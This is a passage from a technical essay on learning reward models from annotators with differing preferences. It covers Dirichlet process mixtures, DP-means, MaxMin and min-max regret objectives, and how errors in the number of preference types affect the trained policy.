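This is EM's formula with the share $w_k$ replaced by $\exp(\mathbb E[\log w_k])$. To calculate the new weight, let $N_k=\sum_i\gamma_{ik}$ be the expected number of members of type $k$. The best $q(v_k)$ is a beta distribution with parameters $1+N_k$ and $a+\sum_{h>k}N_h$, and since $w_k=v_k\prod_{h<k}(1-v_h)$,

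$$\mathbb E[\log w_k]=\mathbb E[\log v_k]+\sum_{h<k}\mathbb E[\log(1-v_h)]$$

Both kinds of term have simple formulas that most statistical software includes. The networks still train on everyone's labels, weighted by responsibility. The only code change is a few lines that compute the weights.

Here are the weights for 1,000 annotators with $a=1$:

| Type | Expected members | Weight in EM | Weight with a Dirichlet process |
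|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 80% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 195 | 19.5% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.46% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.017% |

The weights of the large types hardly change. An empty type keeps a small weight, so it can still gain members, whereas in EM a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

Point estimates take less computation but make overfitting more likely. The full Dirichlet process compares a new type's average fit over $G_0$ with the fit of the existing types, which penalizes types that need a very particular reward function. A point estimate uses the best fit, and a large network can memorize a few people's labels. Suppose each member of type 3 has given 30 labels, and type 3 has memorized them while type 1 gives each a probability of 0.7. Type 3 then gains $30\log(1/0.7)\approx10.7$ in log-probability per person. Its smaller weight subtracts only about 5.2, so its members stay even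 if the type predicts nothing about their future choices. EM has the same problem. A developer can reduce it by computing responsibilities from labels held back from training.

The method also doesn't give a full distribution over the number of types. It captures some uncertainty about each type's share and about which type each person belongs to, but only for one set of reward functions.

### Adding a type when nobody fits

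Kulis and Jordan's *Revisiting k-means* (2011) introduces DP-means, an algorithm that leaves the number of clusters open and is even simpler than variational inference. They started from a Gibbs sampler for a Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians, then shrank the variance of the Gaussians to zero while lowering the concentration parameter to match. In this limit, every cluster assignment becomes certain and the sampler becomes DP-means.

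DP-means starts with one cluster and visits the data points in turn. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster center, but if the squared distance to that center exceeds $\lambda$, the point starts a new cluster. It then recomputes the centers and repeats. Kulis and Jordan prove that these steps never increase the total squared distance plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each cluster. The result can depend on the order of the data, and the developer has to choose $\lambda$. *MAD-Bayes* (2012) extends the same limiting argument to other nonparametric models.

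For reward models, we can replace the squared distance with the negative log-probability of a person's labels:

$$\text{cost}_i(k)=-\sum_j\log p_k(i,j)$$

Chakraborty and colleagues' hard-assignment EM already assigns each annotator to the type with the lowest loss. The DP-means version also trains a new reward model on an annotator's labels if their lowest loss is above $\lambda$. It then minimizes $\sum_i\text{loss}_i(z_i)+\lambda K$, where $z_i$ is annotator $i$'s type and $K$ is the number of types. If the new model fits the annotator's labels almost perfectly, their loss falls by more than the penalty $\lambda$, so the total goes down.

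With 30 labels, a person whose labels each have probability 0.7 has a total loss (negative log-likelihood) of 10.7, and one whose labels each have probability 0.5 has a loss of 20.8. If the threshold is 18, only the second person starts a new type. But someone with 100 labels at 0.7 has a loss of 35.7 and would also start a new type, despite fitting an existing one well. Comparing each person's average loss per label with the threshold fixes this, as long as the training step also gives each person equal weight.

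Careless annotators are a bigger problem. Someone who clicks at random has a loss of about 20.8 under any type that makes cautious predictions, and so does someone with consistent but unusual tastes. The algorithm would open a new type for each of them. To tell them apart, a developer could train the new model on half of the person's labels and open the type only if the model predicts the other half better than the existing types do. With thirty labels, each half would have only fifteen, so this test would often miss real differences. Pooling labels from several poorly fitted annotators before opening a type would make the test more reliable.

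### Fixed features with linear heads

If the network's features stay fixed, even full sampling becomes feasible. The developer runs the network once on each of the 60,000 responses and stores the features. Each type's reward function is then a list of weights, and scoring a pair takes one multiplication per feature.

Suppose each response has 4,096 features. Storing the feature differences for all 30,000 pairs takes about a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes per number. Scoring every pair under four types and eight candidates in each of 5,000 sweeps takes about 7 trillion multiplications, roughly what a language model with 7 billion parameters uses to process 1,000 tokens, so assignment takes very little compute. The sampler still has to update the heads, but with fixed assignments and a Gaussian prior, the posterior over a head's weights has a single peak, which makes sampling much easier.

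Related ranking models already work at a larger scale. *Scalable Bayesian nonparametric regression via a Plackett-Luce model for conditional ranks* (Gray-Davies, Holmes and Caron, 2018) fits a Plackett-Luce model to over 1.3 million rows of US census data, with scores based on more than 100 fixed features. It reduces computation by splitting the likelihood into parts that standard software can fit separately. However, its nonparametric priors describe the distributions of the variables rather than types of people.

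With 4,096 weights per type, random heads would be poor candidates for the same reason that random networks are. Using fewer features or centering the base distribution on the pooled head would help. It is harder to know whether the fixed features capture the differences between people. Barreto and colleagues tried using the last layer of an ordinary reward model and failed, which suggests that a developer should learn the features from labels linked to annotators before freezing them.

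Researchers have trained language-model rewards with soft assignment, hard assignment, and linear heads on a frozen network. Each of the nonparametric methods that need less compute changes one part of such a system. We know of no published language-model reward that uses truncated variational inference over annotator types, DP-means, or Dirichlet process sampling over linear heads.

### Tests in grid worlds

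The closest experiments come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behavior instead of choices between responses. Bighashdel and colleagues combined a Dirichlet process with neural rewards, using a shared network with five hidden layers and a separate linear head for each intention (their term for a type). For each demonstration, their algorithm creates a new random head, computes the probability that the demonstration belongs to each intention, including the new one, and samples an assignment. It then updates the network by gradient descent and removes any empty intentions. This resembles Algorithm 8 with one candidate, except that it trains point estimates of the weights instead of sampling them.

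Bighashdel and colleagues tested their method on simulated grids of up to 32 by 32 squares. When the true number of reward functions varied from one to six, the method was less sensitive to the change than versions fixed at two or five, which did worse when they had too many or too few. This is good evidence that one can learn the number of types together with neural rewards, using 200 training epochs rather than thousands of sampler sweeps. It doesn't show that an open number beats a well-chosen fixed one, because they didn't tune the fixed versions. Results also depended on the concentration parameter. They were best between 0.5 and 1, and above that the method found too many reward functions.

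The random heads may have had an easier task than they would in a language-model reward. Demonstrations in the two harder environments were only eight steps long, so a poor candidate lost less probability relative to an existing type. In our earlier example, a random candidate gives each label probability 0.5, while the existing type gives it 0.6. Before counting the existing type's size, the candidate is 237 times less probable than that type after 30 labels, but only about 4 times less probable after 8.

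*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, July 2026) tries to speed up full sampling by dividing the demonstrations among processors. Its rewards are linear, with 16 features, on a 10 by 10 grid. With 20 demonstrations from two types of expert, 500 sweeps took 134 seconds and assigned every demonstration correctly. The concentration parameter was 5, which implies about eight types on average under the prior, so the data clearly determined the result.

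With three types and 30 demonstrations, the assignments were much less accurate, scoring 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Katupilla and Lakshminath state that the sampler found three types in every run, but also report that on one grid it only briefly held three types before merging two. They blame overlap in the experts' behavior, which would be a problem for any method.

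The parallel version ran 100 sweeps on the two-type problem:

| Processors working in parallel | Time | Speed-up | Assignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 seconds | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.9 seconds | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.7 seconds | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.6 seconds | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.3 seconds | 4.00 | 0.035 |

At the fastest setting, the assignments were close to random. Each processor updated the reward weights independently, and the program treated two types as the same only if their weights agreed to within one millionth. Small differences therefore split one type into several, and with 16 processors the number of types rose to between 16 and 18. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest having the processors assign demonstrations in parallel while one central process updates the weights.

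That design would suit language-model rewards well. The existing reward functions don't change during an assignment step, so many processors can score responses at once without reconciling different versions of a type. But the published test had only 20 demonstrations and 16 weights per type. Katupilla and Lakshminath leave neural rewards for future work.

### Bayesian reward models without types

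Other researchers have made it cheaper to represent uncertainty about a single neural reward. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that a bell-curve posterior over all of a network's weights needs a covariance matrix whose size grows with the square of their number. For 7 billion weights, that is about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets the weights $\theta$ vary only in a few directions around a trained network $\theta_*$:

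$$\theta=\theta_*+Az$$

Here $z$ is a short vector, and the fixed matrix $A$ converts it into changes to the full network's weights. To find useful directions for these changes, Zhou and Biyik train the network on a small initial dataset and look at how its weights change. They then update a posterior over $z$ after each human or simulated choice, approximating the Bradley-Terry probability as linear near the current estimate.

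On simulated control tasks, PreferenceEKF was faster than four other Bayesian methods and matched or beat them in label efficiency and calibration. The experiments did not include preference types or language models, but the method could help with both obstacles to Gibbs sampling. A sampler would only have to update $z$ for each type, and every draw from the prior would be a variation on a trained network instead of a random network.

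Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar compromise in *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, which divides a search space, such as possible drug molecules, into regions with their own smooth functions. They sample the regions but use gradient-based optimization to find a single best setting for each function's smoothness and noise. To score a possible new region, they average over draws from the prior. This works well partly because, when the data are numerical measurements with Gaussian noise, they can average over the functions with an exact formula. Binary choices don't allow the same formula.

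Bayesian reward models also exist for language. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Hong, Tang and Wang train a reward model that reads up to 16 example choices and returns two numbers for each response. When the model compares two responses, the difference between their first numbers gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, and their second numbers give the model's confidence in that probability. This adds little computation, because the model needs only one more output. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples increased.

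This posterior is over the probability of a choice, not over network weights or types. Its confidence depends heavily on the training objective. With the uniform prior that Hong and colleagues use and a penalty weight of 1, their formula for the ideal output after 16 examples equals the posterior after 16 people all choose the same response. The formula depends on the number of examples, regardless of whether the people who gave them agree.

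## Whether uncertainty about the number of types changes the trained model

A developer who has found several types could train one policy for each. But often a single policy has to serve everybody, for instance because nobody knows a new user's type. In that case, the importance of a mistake about K, the number of types, depends on what the developer trains that policy to do.

### Training for the worst-off type

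Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which aims to make the worst-off member of society as well off as possible. With $r_k$ for the reward function of type $k$, the MaxMin objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Each training round first estimates every type's average reward under the current policy. It then updates the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the reward of the type with the lowest average. That type can change from one round to the next.

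On film reviews, where a single reward had led to positive but long-winded text, MaxMin training gave reviews that were both positive and short. The larger tests used the three pairs of opposed groups from the clustering experiment. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the base model, Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often the trained policy won, as judged by the tastes of each group:

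| Groups differ in | MaxMin | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of expertise | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Amount of detail | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendliness | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

At 10:1, the single-reward policy did worse than the untrained base model for every minority, and MaxMin beat it by 10 to 15 points. However, the MaxMin reward models came from evenly split groups, so the 1:1 column, where the gains range from 0.8 to 8 points, is the fairer comparison. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best evidence for MaxMin is that it did better in all six comparisons.

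### What one extra type can do

Suppose 60% of people belong to type 1 and 40% to type 2, and the policy can answer a prompt with A or B:

| Type | Share | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the policy writes A with probability $p$, type 1 gets $0.6+0.4p$ on average and type 2 gets $0.6-0.4p$. Without the KL penalty, MaxMin sets $p=0$, so the policy always writes B. A policy that maximizes the share-weighted average reward always writes A, because A earns 0.68 and B earns 0.60.

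Now suppose the fitting method adds a spurious type with 1% of the annotators and rewards of 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. This type gets $0.1+0.6p$, so B alone would leave it with only 0.1. MaxMin raises $p$ until the spurious type and type 2 are equally badly off:

$$0.6-0.4p=0.1+0.6p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.5$$

The policy now writes A half the time, which lowers type 2 from 0.6 to 0.4 to accommodate people who don't exist. The weighted average hardly changes, and A still scores higher than B, at 0.680 versus 0.595.

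*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem that explains the jump. MaxMin is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average of the types' rewards under the least favorable weights. In the example, those weights are zero for type 1, 60% for type 2 and 40% for the spurious type, even though the spurious type has only 1% of the annotators.

A KL penalty makes the choices less extreme but doesn't remove the problem. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the share of A rises from 2% to 50% under MaxMin, and from 69% to 70% under the weighted average.

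Some mistakes about K are harmless. If the method splits type 2 into two identical copies, the minimum stays the same, and the copies' shares add up to the original 40%. Mistakes cause problems when they add a type whose rewards differ from all the others or merge a real type into another. With $K=1$, the pooled labels favor A, and MaxMin training would leave out type 2's preferences altogether.

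Here a probability for each value of K could improve the decision. Let $q$ be the probability that the extra type is real, and suppose the developer maximizes the expected value of the minimum. For $p$ up to 0.5, this is

$$(1-q)(0.6-0.4p)+q(0.1+0.6p)$$

The expected minimum increases with $p$ only if $q$ is above 0.4. The policy should therefore write B if the extra type is less than 40% likely to be real, and use the even mix otherwise. With $q=0.3$, always writing B gives an expected minimum of 0.45. Finding out first whether the extra type is real would raise that to 0.54. Under the weighted average, finding out would not help, because the policy writes A in either case.

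### Rewards without a common zero

MaxMin has a more basic problem, which arises even if K is right. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding 1 to both of type 2's rewards changes no choice probability. But type 2 then gets 1.2 from A and 1.6 from B, type 1 is worse off under both A and B, and MaxMin switches from B to A. Which type counts as "worst off" can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero for each reward function.

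Wang and colleagues note that if one reward function is lower than the others for every response, the MaxMin policy depends largely on that function. They normalize each type's rewards before comparing them:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y)=r_k(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,r_k(x,y')/\beta}\Big]$$

Adding a constant to $r_k$ does not change the normalized reward, which equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for type $k$ alone. With normalized rewards, the MaxMin policy is proportional to $\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$, so a developer who already has one policy per type only has to find the weights $\lambda_k$ and needs no further reinforcement learning.

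Chidambaram and colleagues use regret instead. A type's regret is the reward it loses because the shared policy isn't its own best policy:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

Constants cancel here too. Their objective minimizes the largest regret, counting negative regret as zero, plus the usual KL penalty. In the example, type 1 has a regret of $0.4(1-p)$ and type 2 a regret of $0.4p$, which gives an even mix. The spurious type has a regret of $0.6(1-p)$ and moves the answer to 60% A. Without a KL penalty, the share of answers that are A is:

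| Types in the model | MaxMin | Min-max regret | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 and the spurious one | 50% | 60% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues' normalization gives almost the same answers as regret in this example when $\beta=0.1$.

Using regret gives every type's rewards a common zero point but not a common unit. If the spurious type were overfit to a few labels and its two scores differed by 6 instead of 0.6, the min-max regret policy would write A 94% of the time. Bradley-Terry sets the scale of rewards by how consistently people choose, and a person may choose consistently because they care a lot or because they read carefully. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates people's rationality together with the rewards of the answers.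 That can account for careless labeling, but choices alone still don't show whether a loss of 0.4 is as bad for one type as for another. Rescaling every type's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would treat a mild preference and a strong one as equal.

### Results for min-max regret

Minimizing the largest regret exactly would require generating new text throughout training and keeping all K policies in memory, so Chidambaram and colleagues use a less demanding approximation. Each type starts with the same weight $w_k$, and annotator $i$'s labels get the weight $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is the responsibility from EM. They then train with weighted DPO for a few batches, measure each type's regret, give more weight to types with high regret, and repeat.

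They compared the result with a single DPO model and with an equal mix of the types' policies. The table lists the regrets of the four types in each fitted model:

| Data and fitted type | Min-max regret | One DPO model | Equal mix of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country opinions, type 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Country opinions, type 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Country opinions, type 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
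| Country opinions, type 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalities, type 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Personalities, type 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Personalities, type 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Personalities, type 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the largest regret fell by 46% on the opinion data and 17% on the personality data. Some of this reduction may have little to do with fairness. When all types have equal weight, every annotator counts equally, as in ordinary DPO. With the learning rate of 0.01 and 20 rounds that Chidambaram and colleagues report, the weights would change only modestly, since a type whose regret stayed at 3.18 would end with less than twice the weight of a type with no regret. Differences in the length of training could also have contributed.

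The personality experiment shows the risk of using the wrong K. The data contain three personalities, but the model has four types, two of which have positive regret. Chidambaram and colleagues don't report which personality each type corresponds to, so the type that the policy protects most could be only part of one personality. Readers can't check this from the table because it gives regret for the fitted types.

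### Maximizing the average reward

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single policy should maximize the average reward across users. They start from the fact that choices don't determine the zero point of each type's rewards, so many sets of reward functions fit the same choices. A sound rule for combining the types' rewards should rank the responses the same way whichever set is used. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards, possibly plus a constant, does this. For example, adding 1 to type 2's rewards raises the average for both A and B by 0.4, so A stays ahead.

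They conclude that MaxMin is not well defined. Their proof covers rules that combine rewards for one response at a time. MaxMin-RLHF averages over responses before taking the minimum, but the shift from B to A shows that it has the same defect. Among weighted sums, they prefer the plain average of people's rewards because any other weights would count some people more than others.

Ordinary DPO doesn't maximize this average. Shirali and colleagues show that with unlimited data it ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. They give an example with three equally common types and summaries of three lengths:

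| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first because it beats each of the others with 50.3% of the vote. The logistic function flattens strong preferences, so a reward of 4 counts for much less than four times a reward of 1.

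The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as responses and estimated the reward of each for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With all alternatives equally common, the Borda count favored the third answer, which no group ranked first. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives, with preferences held fixed, changed the Borda winner.

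To maximize average reward, a developer needs to know who gave which labels. Suppose A gets 60% of the vote against B. This could happen if everyone slightly prefers A, with a reward gap of 0.41. It could also happen if 80% of people prefer A by 1.1 and the other 20% prefer B by 8, which makes B better on average by about 0.7. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the average reward from anonymous choices.

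Shirali and colleagues can add an approximate correction to DPO if every label comes with a second label from the same annotator. When every type labels every pair, they find a loss that leads to the right policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such loss can use the remaining pairs. A developer who wants to use all the labels has to train separate reward models for individuals or types and average them.

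Errors in K have little effect on this average because it is taken over people, and the developer can divide them into types in any way that predicts their rewards accurately. But being taken over people also makes the average unattractive to anyone who wants to protect minorities. In the example, it favors A, which leaves 40% of people with a reward of 0.2, even though B would give everyone 0.6. An extra type that preferred B by 0.6 would have to make up about 12% of the population for the average to favor B.

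### When the worst-off type is small

MaxMin can also fail a real but small group, because its policy depends on an accurate estimate of that group's rewards. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) study this problem in *SharedRep-RLHF* for groups whose members the developer already knows. If each group has its own reward model, the bound on the model's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels from that group. A group that supplies 1% of the labels therefore has a bound about ten times as large as if it had supplied all of them.

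SharedRep-RLHF pools part of the work. A linear layer trained on everyone's labels turns the language model's features into a few shared traits, and each group has its own short list of weights on those traits. The policy step still uses MaxMin. Mukherjee and colleagues tested three tasks, including film reviews and school math problems. In the film reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted brevity and positive sentiment. In the school math problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score:

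| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Math, MaxMin-RLHF | Math, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fell well short of a MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards, which scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. Sharing helped most when the minority was small, with the largest gain at 1% on reviews and at 5% on math. On math, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the minority then had enough labels of its own and the shared traits constrained the model. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

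Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how many labels it takes to identify the worst-off group. They equate this group with the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning the one least particular about which response it gets. The number of labels grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap in entropy between this group and the next, so halving the gap requires 16 times as many. But the equivalence can't hold for arbitrary reward functions, because adding a constant to one group's rewards leaves the entropy of its ideal policy unchanged but can make another group the worst off. The guarantee therefore needs some condition that fixes the zero point of each group's rewards.

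These results limit how much leaving the number of types open can help small groups under MaxMin. A Dirichlet process might detect a group with 1% of the annotators, but the policy would then depend heavily on a reward function learned from that group's few labels. Sharing features across groups would help more than estimating K more accurately.

### Whether more annotators reveal the true number

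A Dirichlet process mixture may not converge to the right K, even as data accumulate. In *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency for the Number of Components* (2013), Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of normals with the correct variance to data from a single normal distribution. As the data grew, the posterior probability that there was only one component went to zero. In 2014 they extended the inconsistency result to a wide class of mixtures with a fixed concentration parameter.

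To see why, suppose $n$ annotators all share one reward function. Under the prior, a grouping that puts one particular annotator in a separate type and the rest together is $a/(n-1)$ times as probable as the grouping with everyone together, where $a$ is the concentration parameter. Any of the $n$ annotators could be the separate one, so the combined odds are $an/(n-1)$, or about $a$, however large $n$ is.

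The labels don't remove this possibility. For each person, they multiply the odds by the ratio of the probability of that person's labels under a new type to their probability under the shared type. This ratio averages exactly 1 over people who belong to the shared type. With many annotators, the posterior odds of a lone outsider against a single type are therefore about $a$, and the probability of a single type can't exceed $1/(1+a)$. This upper bound is 98% for $a=0.025$, 50% for $a=1$ and 17% for $a=5$. The possibility of splinter groups of two or more people lowers the bound further.

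These extra types tend to be tiny, so they barely affect an average weighted by type size. MaxMin and min-max regret don't weight types by size, so a type with one member can determine the policy.

One way to make the posterior on K more reliable is to put a prior on the concentration parameter $a$ and learn it from the data. In *Clustering Consistency with Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2023), Ascolani, Lijoi, Rebaudo and Zanella proved that this can make the number of clusters consistent for certain classes of finite mixtures. Intuitively, when the data contain few types, the learned $a$ moves towards zero, and the limit $1/(1+a)$ rises towards 1.

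A mixture of finite mixtures puts a prior directly on K, the number of types, and then draws each type's share. Miller and Harrison developed this approach in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (2018) and showed that samplers designed for the Dirichlet process need only small changes to fit it. If the model of each component is correct, the posterior on K generally concentrates on the true number. This approach is therefore better than the Dirichlet process for a developer who mainly wants to know K.

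But the model of each component is never exactly correct. Cai, Campbell and Broderick proved in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (2021) that even a slight error in the assumed shape of the components can make the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components go to zero as data accumulate. This happens because the model keeps adding components to approximate a shape it can't otherwise produce. In a reward model, the error could be that members of a type differ a little from one another, or that people's choices don't quite follow Bradley-Terry. As more annotators were added, the estimated K would keep rising even if the population had a few clear groups.

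These theorems concern full posteriors over fairly simple components, and nobody has shown how they carry over to neural rewards with point estimates. They are still good reason for developers not to give every fitted type equal influence over the policy. One compromise is to maximize the average reward of the worst-off fifth of people. In the example, this selects B both before and after the spurious type appears, because that type makes up only a twentieth of the worst-off fifth. The spurious type would have to make up more than 8% of the population to change the policy. But a real group of 1% would also lose most of its protection.

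### Decisions that could use the uncertainty

Uncertainty about types may be more useful for deciding what to do next than for training one fixed policy. In the earlier example of a person who fitted neither of two types, the Dirichlet process gave roughly equal probability to type 2 and a new type after ten labels. A mixture with K fixed at two would give type 2 a probability of 94%. A developer using the Dirichlet process could therefore see that this person should be asked for more labels. A developer with a fixed mixture could get a similar warning by checking how well each person's best type predicts their choices, but would have to choose the threshold for a poor fit.

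The same check can reveal small groups. If the model fits several people poorly and they give similar answers, the developer can recruit more people like them before deciding whether the group should influence the policy. How much to spend on this depends on the objective, as did the value of finding out about the spurious type.

During use, the system can also delay answering when it is unsure of the user's type. Suppose a new user has a 60% chance of being type 1 and a 40% chance of being type 2. Answering A has an expected reward of 0.68, and answering B has 0.60. First asking a question that reveals the user's type raises the expected reward to $0.6\times1.0+0.4\times0.6=0.84$, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user reduces the reward by less than 0.16. The same calculation works with a finite mixture. An open K adds the possibility that the user belongs to no known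 type, in which case the question might need more than two answer options.

Published work tests only parts of this question. Liu and colleagues build confidence intervals for rewards and use them when selecting the best of several generated responses, but the intervals don't account for uncertainty about the number of types. In Puech and colleagues' tutoring simulation, one wide distribution did about as well as a mixture, which suggests that separating types may matter little when the system can keep learning about each user. We know of no experiment that trains language-model policies with and without uncertainty about K and compares how well they serve people. Such an experiment could reuse one set of labels, vary K and the objective separately, and score every policy on held-out people whose groups the fitted model did not define.
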